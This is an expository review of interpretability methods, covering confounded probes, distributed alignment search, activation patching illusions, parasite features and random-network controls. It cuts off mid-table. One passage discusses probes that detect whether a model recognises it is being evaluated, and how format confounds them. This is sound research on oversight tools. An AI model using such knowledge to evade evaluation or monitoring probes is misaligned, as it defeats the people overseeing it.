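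The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence than it looks. In another experiment with the same models, probes trained on one harmful dataset missed at least 56% of the harmful requests in two others, so they evidently tended to classify unfamiliar inputs as harmless. If the paraphrasing experiment's probes did the same, they would score well on harmless paraphrases regardless of what they had learned. Paraphrasing the *harmful* requests as well would have shown whether they had this tendency.

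When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests, they asked for replacements that sound or look like the original word, and suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some of the rewrites may therefore be closer to garbled harmful requests than to ordinary harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether requests were harmful. The models were right at least 96% of the time, which they take as evidence that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they asked about the original requests and the ordinary instructions, in which form and harm are still correlated. Asking about the rewrites would have been a much better test.

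They got similar results with three types of classifier and conclude that shallow pattern-matching is inherent to probing. But all three were trained on the same data, in which every request with the suspicious form was harmful. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, changed the training data in a similar case and got a different answer. The probes in that paper are meant to detect whether a model is facing an evaluation or a real user. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and real chats, which also differ in format.

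A probe trained this way on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified 94.5% of real users' requests as evaluations after a language model had rewritten them as benchmark questions. Giving the requests a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, which suggests that the layout caused the errors, not the tone. When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of context and format, the error rate fell to 7.2%.

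This agrees with what balanced training did for the restaurant and biography probes, but it does not show that the new probe detects evaluations. Its test examples came from the same datasets as its training examples, and all the "real user" examples, rewritten or not, came from a single collection of chats. The informal evaluations were opening lines from a dialogue-comprehension test, which hardly look like evaluations on their own. A probe could do well by recognising what people in that collection tend to ask about.

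### Edits that change more than they should

Asking a language model to change one attribute of a text can also change others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) examines how particular attributes affect the scores given by reward models, which rate the quality of a language model's answers. In one experiment, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would make the opening vowel appear to have lowered the score by 2 points.

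Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. Changing that review back to begin with a vowel left the typos fixed and the score at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. Editing in both directions, as Klein did for biographies and product reviews, gives some of the same protection. Suppose adding a negation changes the score by d + e and removing one changes it by −d + e, where e is a side effect of rewriting. After reversing the sign of the second change, the average is d. (The cancellation is complete only with equal numbers of edits in each direction.)

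A side effect of an edit can also hide a confound. Some of Devbunova's benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included an answer. Before these were removed, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the rewrites as evaluations.

Judges catch some of these faults. According to the restaurant dataset's human labels, 94% of the edits that both of Klein's judges accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits checked. The judges also rejected half of the correct edits. When Klein planted errors in good edits, both judges accepted a reversed opinion at most 10% of the time, but they usually accepted a small change of fact.

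The judges did not agree closely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.18 on the negation edits and 0.55 on the gender edits. Two other language models read a sample of the accepted negation edits and rated 12% and 22% of them as wrong. The choice of filter affects the size of the results on restaurant reviews. Without a filter, the range for Qwen's near-best probes there would have been 0.61 to 1.15 instead of 0.46 to 0.89. The choice of filter hardly affects how the probes rank by sensitivity.

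Sometimes a confound can't be edited cleanly because it is partly a component of the concept. Klein tried a fifth setting, with toxicity as the concept and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the confound. After training with 90% agreement, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. But the judges accepted only 13% of the edits that swapped one of these groups for Christians or straight people, and 29% of the swaps in the other direction. For example, if a comment says that a baker discriminated against a gay couple, making the couple straight also changes what the baker is accused of. Klein therefore left this setting out of the main results.

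Negation has a milder version of the problem, since replacing "not good" with "bad" makes the complaint a little stronger. The same difficulty affects statistical checks that involve no editing. Li and colleagues built a score for gratitude in online comments and found that topic explained 78% of its variance, which they treat as a warning sign. But their topic variables came from word counts, and the highest-scoring comments were like "Thanks!!". Counting the word "thanks" as a topic treats it as a confound, although it is one of the main ways people express gratitude.

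### A score that fails and information that is missing

An edit to the input can lower a probe's accuracy because of a problem with the probe or with the activations. All the experiments above that edited a probe's input kept the probe fixed, so their results don't show which was responsible. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, edited true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them, and then trained new probes on the edited text. On simple statements, probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model began with AUROCs of at least 0.96, which fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. Since these probes were trained on the same kind of text they were tested on, the decline suggests that the model itself separated true from false less clearly, a problem that better training data for the probe would not fully fix.

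Even perfect edits show only what a direction's score tracks in the text. To find out whether the model uses that direction when it answers whether the waiters were polite, a researcher has to change the activation rather than the text.

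## How patching a direction can give the right answer by a route the model does not use

If patching along a direction changes the answer as predicted, some route leads from that direction to the output. But when the model runs normally, the concept may affect the output by a different route.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

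y = 2h₂ + h₃

so the output always equals the input. The unit h₁ copies the input but has no effect on the output, which makes it *causally disconnected*. The unit h₂ could change the output but is 0 for every input, which makes it *dormant*. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The two hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and a successful patch should give an output of 5.

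| Patched | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the right answer without changing h₃. The two states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along the direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to the base state gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch turns the difference in h₁, which does not affect the output, into a change in h₂, which no input activates.

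Patching the direction works for every pair of inputs, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. This result requires only a disconnected direction along which the inputs' activations differ and a dormant direction that can change the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that combining the two in equal parts has the strongest effect.

Both conditions should be common in transformers. Each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values, compresses them into 768 numbers and adds those to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected. If the layer's input contains information about a concept, some of those dimensions will probably vary with the concept. The remaining dimensions can move the residual stream in almost any direction, including one that later layers use. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such a misleading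 direction in most feed-forward layers that lie between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream.

### A case in GPT-2

One example comes from a task that researchers already understood fairly well. GPT-2 small completes "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and co-workers had traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, John, into the residual stream. Heads in later layers use this signal to find the other name and copy it. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute very little.

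Makelov and colleagues patched in activations from the same sentence with Mary and John in the opposite order. If a patch transfers the position signal, the later heads should attend to the wrong position and the model should answer "John". They trained one DAS direction in the feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream just after it. They then measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference, the log-odds of "Mary" over "John". A 100% reduction makes the two names equally likely.

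| Patched | Feed-forward layer: reduction | IIA | Residual stream: reduction | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A typical logit difference of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1 for "Mary". Patching the direction reduces that difference by 46.7%, which lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1, a large effect for one direction in one layer. Yet copying the entire feed-forward activation, including its component along that direction, slightly raised the odds of "Mary". So in normal operation, this layer does not pass on the information that the direction seems to carry.

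Overfitting does not explain the result, since the test sentences used names, objects, places and a sentence pattern that did not appear in training. The layer's learned weights don't explain it either, because Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing those weights with random ones.

In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part of the direction, which the three main name-copying heads ignore, made little difference. Patching the whole activation had a similar effect to patching the direction. The DAS direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. These results are good evidence that the residual-stream direction carries the position signal. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream because it is a bottleneck, whereas information can bypass a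 feed-forward layer.

The same mechanism may explain why facts can be edited in layers that don't seem to store them, which Hase and co-workers had found using a method called ROME. ROME makes a small change to a feed-forward layer's weights so that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with, for example, "Rome". In GPT2-XL, a larger model, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by changing the activation along one direction. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the edits had almost no effect. An edit is supposed to change the model, so it can legitimately use a dormant pathway, but its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

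### A reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by the developers of DAS, objects to calling these directions illusions. It first addresses the test in which Makelov and colleagues remove a direction's disconnected part and treat the direction as suspect if the effect mostly disappears. When Wu and colleagues apply this test to h₃ in the three-unit network, h₃ fails even though it is plainly the correct direction.

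The output depends on the hidden state only through its component along (0, 2, 1). The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. Patching with (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone changes the base state by (0, 0.32, 0.16) and raises the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching with the full direction raises it to 5. By this test, 80% of the correct direction's effect comes from the part that does not affect the output.

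The figure of 1.8 depends on using (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length of 0.45. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. After rescaling, the patch changes the state by (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, so the correct direction passes. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code does rescale and think this strengthens their objection, but in this example rescaling removes the discrepancy.

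However, the test cannot identify the correct direction in this network, with or without rescaling. The part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 that affects the output also lies along (0, 2, 1), so it also gives 5 after rescaling, and both directions pass. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the correct one. The test may be more informative in GPT-2, where the part that affects the output can lie anywhere in a 768-dimensional space.

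Wu and colleagues also point out that the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 had an IIA of only 4.2%, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. They repeated the experiment and got about 4% in the feed-forward layer and 70% in the residual stream. In their view, an IIA of 4% means that DAS failed to find anything, so the result does not show DAS making a false discovery.

They distrust the logit difference because it can change by a large percentage without changing the model's behaviour. If a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.505 and "John" 0.495, lowering the first to 0.5025 reduces the logit difference by about half. This warning is fair, but GPT-2 usually starts from odds of 33 to 1, so a 46.7% reduction is substantial. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer. Three contributions of 46.7% would be enough to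 reverse the answer.

The criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that many directions could make a model give one particular answer, and that these directions need not work for any other fact. The GPT-2 names experiment does not have this problem.

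### What remains of the dispute

Wu and colleagues agree that directions of this kind will be common in feed-forward layers. They regard them as a fact about the geometry of activations, and say that a well-supported case would be evidence of "latent causal structure". This is reasonable as a claim that the layer could carry the position of a name, but it doesn't show that the layer does so when GPT-2 completes the sentence, because copying the whole layer from the other sentence doesn't have the effect that patching the direction has.

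Requiring a high IIA would have excluded the feed-forward direction in GPT-2. But the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has a perfect IIA in the three-unit network, so patching a direction with a high IIA can still give the right answer by a route the model does not use.

Identifying the route the small network uses is also harder than it seems. Makelov and colleagues show that after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer's coordinates, (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes the direction that carries the input, and the other two coordinates become disconnected and dormant. The original and rotated networks give the same output for every input. Saying that the network uses h₃ therefore requires a reason to treat the three original units as its real parts. They argue that a transformer provides such a reason, because its attention heads and feed-forward layers do recognisably different jobs.

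The model might still use the feed-forward direction if the layer carries the position signal twice, with opposite effects that cancel when the whole layer is patched. In the three-unit network, for example, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4 and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out for any one layer. They find it unlikely as a general explanation because almost every feed-forward layer in between would need to contain a pair of strong signals that cancel almost exactly, and because they found a misleading direction even with random weights. The existence of such a direction therefore tells us little about what the layer learned in training.

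### Patched states that no input produces

In the three-unit network, checking whether any input produces the patched state does not show whether the patch used the wrong route. Every input produces a state of the form (x, 0, x), so none produces (3, 2, 1), the state that results from the wrong-route patch. But patching the correct unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either and which is slightly farther from the nearest natural state (a distance of 2.83 against 2.45).

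Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is a general feature of patching. Suppose a model's natural states for some class fill a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, the rightmost state is (r, 0) and the top state is (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost state with the second coordinate of the top state gives (r, r), which is √2 × r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoid this problem.

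The researchers also compared natural and altered states in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They altered the states by adding a difference of means, by replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and by using a version of DAS. All three methods produced states that differed measurably from the natural ones. As Grant and colleagues say, this difference does not make the conclusions of such experiments wrong.

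They call a divergence *harmless* when it does not affect the later computation that a claim concerns. For example, suppose a model uses only the sign of one coordinate, and natural inputs give that coordinate a value near 5 whenever a second coordinate is high. Patching in a value of 1 while the second is high creates a combination the model has never produced, but the sign is still positive, so the later computation does not change.

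A divergence is *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway, or prepares a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four inputs to a layer of three units:

- u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- u₂ = h₂ − 0.5
- u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Each unit outputs 0 if its value is negative. The network answers "class A" if the three outputs add up to more than 0. Each class contains two natural states. The difference of means between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The researchers add this vector to the class B states to turn them into class A.

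| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) + difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) + difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Judged by the answers alone, the intervention is a complete success, since both altered states give "class A". However, the state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives that answer only through u₃, which is 0 for every natural state. The other altered state gives it through u₁, as a natural class A state can.

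Grant and colleagues suggest checking a result by moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. For the state that used u₃, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the sum drops to 0, and the answer is no longer "class A". They take this as confirmation that the effect came from the divergence. But the check is too strict, because (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is the average of the two class A states and the network does not classify it as class A. A valid intervention could therefore fail the check too.

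Activating u₃ can also have effects that the original test misses. An extended test adds a third possible answer, class C, and a context-dependent number that favours class C as it grows. For natural states, the answer becomes C only when this number exceeds 1.25, but for the altered state that activates u₃, it becomes C at 0.75. An experiment that kept the number below 0.75 would show only that the intervention produced class A.

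Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, for example, patching h₃ gives the state (1, 0, 5), and patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1). Both produce the same output as the natural state (5, 0, 5), so neither divergence matters to a claim about the output alone. Only (3, 2, 1) is a problem for a claim about which unit carries the input. The three units contribute 0, 0 and 5 to the output both in the natural state and after patching h₃, but they contribute 0, 4 and 1 after patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2.

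One remedy is to train DAS to keep its patched states close to natural ones. For each patch, Grant and colleagues average the natural states that have the values the patch should produce, and penalise the patched state's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. In a synthetic task, directions trained with a version of this penalty also transferred better to classes that were absent from training. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and they don't have a general method for recognising which divergences are pernicious.

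### How a part can do more than the whole

Oddly, patching only the DAS direction in GPT-2's residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole state, which includes that direction, reduced it by 123.6%. Such results are common. On the linguistic tasks of *CausalGym*, the DAS score is typically two to three times the score for patching the whole state.

A larger effect might seem to show that DAS has isolated the concept from everything that interferes with it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that this does not follow. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. Patching the whole state changes the output by about w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length one adds only d(d·Δ) to the state, so it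 changes the output by about

(w·d)(d·Δ)

If we split the state into perpendicular directions d, the pieces d(d·Δ) add up to Δ. When the output responds roughly linearly to the change, the effects of patching each piece separately add up to roughly the effect of patching all of Δ. One piece can then have a larger effect than all of Δ only if the other pieces together move the output the opposite way.

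The three-unit network is linear, so the effects of patching along orthogonal directions that span its state add up exactly to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃ changes the output by 4, −4 and 4, respectively. These add up to 4, the change from patching the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example in which the best direction beats the whole. The concept changes the state by Δ = (1, 0), and the output has the gradient w = (1, 1), at 45 degrees to that change. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. So does patching along (1, 0), which is the concept's own direction. But the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), gives

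(0.92 + 0.38) × 0.92 ≈ 1.207

Patching this direction has a larger effect because it moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the concept never changes that coordinate. Patching the perpendicular direction moves the coordinate back by the same amount and has an effect of −0.207, so the two effects sum to 1. The direction with the larger effect therefore matches the concept less well than (1, 0) does.

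If θ is the angle between the change in the state and the gradient, the largest effect a single direction can have, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

(1 + 1/cos θ) / 2

At 45 degrees the formula gives 1.207. It assumes that all pairs of inputs share one gradient direction, which is nearly true at a model's last state before the output if the task has only two possible answers. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7 degrees at that state, for which the formula gives 3.3. Patching a direction there can typically move the answer more than three times as far as patching the whole state.

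When Δ and w are at 90 degrees, patching the whole state has no effect and the ratio is undefined, but patching a single direction can still change the output. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), patching the direction halfway between them changes the output by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this case, where the direction gives equal weight to a disconnected coordinate (the first) and a dormant one (the second).

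### Changing only the training objective

The usual DAS loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more likely, even after the patch has as much effect as the source input itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore suspected that the training objective caused the large effects.

The first test of this used the last state before the output. Copying that entire state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, so it provides a known reference. The experiments covered 14 models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on up to 90 tasks. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction had a larger effect than the whole state. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the whole-state effect in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model.

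The researchers then trained DAS again from the same starting directions, changing only the objective, which now penalised the squared distance between the patch's effect and the effect of replacing the whole input. The resulting directions' effects differed from this target by a median of only 3.0%. This shows that the size of a DAS effect largely depends on what its training rewards. It does not show that the new directions represent the concept better, since they were trained to match the target.

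Inside the network, the effect of patching a direction has to be compared with the effect of patching the whole state at the same location. Tanyel and Ayvaz made this comparison at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six smaller models. Patching the direction found by DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though they detected no positive effect from patching the whole state. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input, but one in ten exceeded 43%.

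Using the effect of replacing the whole input as the target for the squared error did not solve the problem here, because a single location normally produces only part of that effect. Most of the excess disappeared when the target was instead the effect of replacing the whole state at that location.

In one example, researchers gave a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters a positive film review ending "I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". At layer 10, they patched the verb "cherished" with activations from a negative review. Patching the verb's whole state moved the answer only about a tenth as far as replacing the entire review, but patching just the DAS direction moved it 86% as far.

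Most of that difference came from attention. When the researchers held the later attention patterns fixed at their values from the unpatched run, the DAS effect fell to 9%. The patch had evidently made later tokens attend to the verb much more than normal. Across all locations, holding attention fixed removed 58% of DAS's total excess over whole-state patching, but only about 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

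These results change how we should read DAS's lead over linear probes and differences of means in *CausalGym*, because much of that lead comes from DAS having a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the benchmark's released code swaps the token positions of the base and source, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, probes and differences of means came close to the whole-state effect on those tasks, while DAS still exceeded it.

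For any learned direction, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state at the same location, the ratio between that effect and the direction's effect, and how much of the direction's effect remains when attention is held fixed. If patching the whole state has no effect there, a large effect from patching the direction is not evidence that the model uses that location.

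### Linking two concepts that the model keeps apart

In the GPT-2 example, the dormant direction concerned the same concept as the rest of the patch, the position of a name. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a case in which a patch joins two unrelated concepts. An English verb agrees with its subject's number but not its gender. Sutter and colleagues imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no effect on anything. They then consider a direction halfway between that neuron and the model's direction for the verb's number.

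Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "The man next to the counter" and 3 for "The woman next to the counter". The number coordinate is −1 in both sentences, and the model answers *are* only when the number coordinate is positive. The states, written as (gender, number), are (−3, −1) and (3, −1), which differ by (6, 0). Patching from the second sentence into the first along (1, 1)/√2 adds (3, 3) and gives (0, 2), so the model continues with *are*. This makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb.

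Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They report such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using a version of DAS that allows slightly more flexible linear maps than the usual rotations. The model uses the number direction all the time, unlike the dormant direction of Makelov and colleagues, so a search for dormant units would miss the problem. The defence that the patch has revealed latent causal structure is also less convincing here, because the model's ability to form plurals does not depend on gender.

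Comparing the patch with the whole state does reveal the problem in the imagined case. Copying the woman's entire state gives (3, −1), and the model correctly continues with *is*.

### Limits of whole-state patching as a reference

The same comparison would not detect the misleading direction in the three-unit network, because patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output from 1 to 5, and so does patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge this limitation. Their comparison tests whether an effect is too large, but a direction can have an effect of the right size by a route the model does not use.

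The comparison can also raise doubts about a direction that other evidence supports. Patching the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than patching the whole state, even though that direction closely matches what the name-copying heads respond to. The excess is a reason not to treat 140.7% as a measure of how much the model relies on the direction, but it doesn't justify rejecting the direction.

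Whole-state patching can also create unnatural combinations, because later layers receive a mixture of activations from two runs when a researcher patches only some token positions. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, patching just the adjective and the verb of a film review moved the answer about 20% further than replacing the whole review.

A whole-state patch at one location can also miss information that affects the output only in combination with information from another location. Suppose an output equals a × b, where a and b come from separate components and are both 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. Patching either component alone leaves the output at 0, but patching both changes it to 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly allow for this by also patching each location together with one other region of the same layer, but this would still miss an effect that requires three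 regions.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study this problem when one component feeds another. If component A feeds component B, patching A lets B respond as it normally would, and patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither experiment shows what would happen if A changed and B did not respond. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, patching both components together would have made the kind of interaction they predicted more than ten times as visible (in mean square).

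That measures how well an experiment could detect an interaction, not how strong the interaction is. Kadu and colleagues then measured the strength of one interaction directly in the GPT-2 circuit for names. They changed a head that writes the position signal and checked whether a name-copying head's output still had the same effect on the answer. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size. For that connection, at least, patching one head at a time gave nearly the right answer.

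## Held-out inputs and untrained networks as checks on learned interventions

DAS trains a direction to produce particular answers, so a high IIA on the training pairs may show only that the search found a direction that fits those pairs. Researchers usually also test the direction on new pairs. This test is more informative when the search has less freedom to fit and when the new pairs differ more from the training pairs. Untrained networks are a useful check on both conditions, because nobody expects random weights to implement the hypothesised algorithm.

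### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS rotates the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when an arbitrary reversible function replaces the rotation. They call this function an *alignment map*. They proved that some map gives a perfect IIA for any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

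- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

In a simplified version of the argument, we number the inputs and suppose that the map turns the activation for input 3 into the pair (3, 3) and the activation for input 7 into (7, 7). Patching the first coordinate from input 7 into input 3 gives (7, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can choose a map that turns it back into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. With 100 inputs there are 9,900 such pairs, and a complicated enough map can turn each one into a suitable activation. The map then carries out the algorithm,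 and the network only turns the chosen activations into answers.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map. In one experiment, a small network took two pairs of vectors and judged whether the pairs were of the same kind, either both matching or both mismatched. Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the network stores a copy of the first vector. A flexible map (a reversible neural network) trained on 1.28 million examples never exceeded an IIA of 55%, even on those examples. When trained on 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99% on them, presumably by memorising them.

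Flexible maps can still make a wrong algorithm look right on new data. Sutter and colleagues trained another small network to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)" by storing the two bracketed values. The formula "B and (A or C)" always gives the same answer but uses different intermediate values. With a rotation, the IIA at the second layer was nearly perfect for the algorithm the network was trained to use and about 75% for the other. With a flexible map, the IIA was almost the same for both.

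### A random language model with familiar and new names

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a version of the names task studied in GPT-2. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should answer "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or second person introduced, then names the other one. The score depends only on which of the two names the model gives the higher probability, so random guessing gets 50%.

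With a flexible map at the middle layer, models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% on held-out sentences. These models can't do the task, so the theorem's fifth assumption fails. But patching between two different sentences creates a combination that neither produces, which lets the map supply an answer the model would not have given by itself. (The result did not depend on one lucky set of weights, although training the map failed for one of five versions of the 410-million-parameter model.)

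The held-out sentences were new, but their names also occurred in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and evaluation, they could no longer align the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model, even with a flexible map. The fully trained model still had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with a flexible map and reasonably high IIA with a rotation.

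A likely explanation is that a random network gives each name an arbitrary vector, so training a map on "Juana" doesn't help it handle names outside its training data. The trained network seems to represent the order of the names in a similar way whatever the names are. A test of a DAS direction should therefore hold out whole entities, such as names or cities, and not only sentences.

A trained model could pass this test without using the hypothesised algorithm. Training also makes the vectors for different names more alike in general, which could help a map transfer whether or not the model can do the task. Sutter and colleagues ran the new-names control only on the largest model. Running it on the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which have learned about names but fail the task, would help separate these explanations.

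New entities are also a weak test if they closely resemble the old ones. In the experiment with four vectors, the test vectors were newly drawn at random, yet flexible maps reached an IIA above 80% on untrained networks. Each vector had only four coordinates and each map was trained on over a million examples, so a map could probably treat a new vector like nearby ones from training.

### What the random networks leave open about linear maps

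The theorem does not cover rotations. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the IIA from a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the IIA from the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests linear representations but say they can't justify the inference formally. The rotation's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may itself supply part of the answer.

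Restricting the search to linear maps may lose little. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. The paper also notes a concern in neuroscience that even arbitrary linear maps may be too permissive.

*Parasite Features*, the later paper by Sutter and colleagues, makes that concern precise. In the earlier example of a patch that links a subject's gender to the verb's number, the gender coordinate differed by 6 between the two sentences. It had to differ by a large amount because patching along a single direction can move the number coordinate by at most half the gender difference. If the states, written as (gender, number), were instead (−0.5, −1) for the man and (0.5, −1) for the woman, patching along (1, 1)/√2 would raise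 the number coordinate only to −0.5, and the verb would stay singular.

A general linear map can amplify the difference. Given the gender difference of 1, it can add 1 to the gender coordinate and 3 to the number coordinate. The man's state becomes (0.5, 2) and the model continues with *are*. But if two sentences about men differed by 0.4 in gender, patching between them with the same map would raise the number coordinate by 1.2 and wrongly produce a plural.

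Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can link any two such directions if examples within a class vary little enough compared with both the gap between the classes and the distance to the point where the answer changes. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

They also test a hypothesis that sounds reasonable, that Llama 3.1 8B stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, patching that variable from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not do this consistently, but adding a linear step on just two coordinates had a strong effect on held-out sums.

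However, deleting those two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random ones left it at 99.12% on average. The model may have a backup, so the small drop doesn't prove that it never uses them. But the same kind of map could make the carry change the sum by amounts other than 10, which is not part of any sensible method of addition. Success on held-out sums is therefore weak evidence for the carry variable, even with a linear map.

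### Alpaca and a random LLaMA

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) made an earlier comparison with a random network, using only linear maps. The paper introduced a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch, and applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca should say "yes" only if the amount is within the range. Alpaca answers correctly 85% of the time.

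Wu and colleagues compared several algorithms that Alpaca might use. One checks whether the amount is above the lower limit, and another checks both limits separately. A third works out the middle of the range and measures the distance from it, and a fourth stores the range as a single variable. They then tested whether the subspaces they had found for the limit checks still worked after changes to the prompt:

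| Hypothesis or change | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 85% | 90% |
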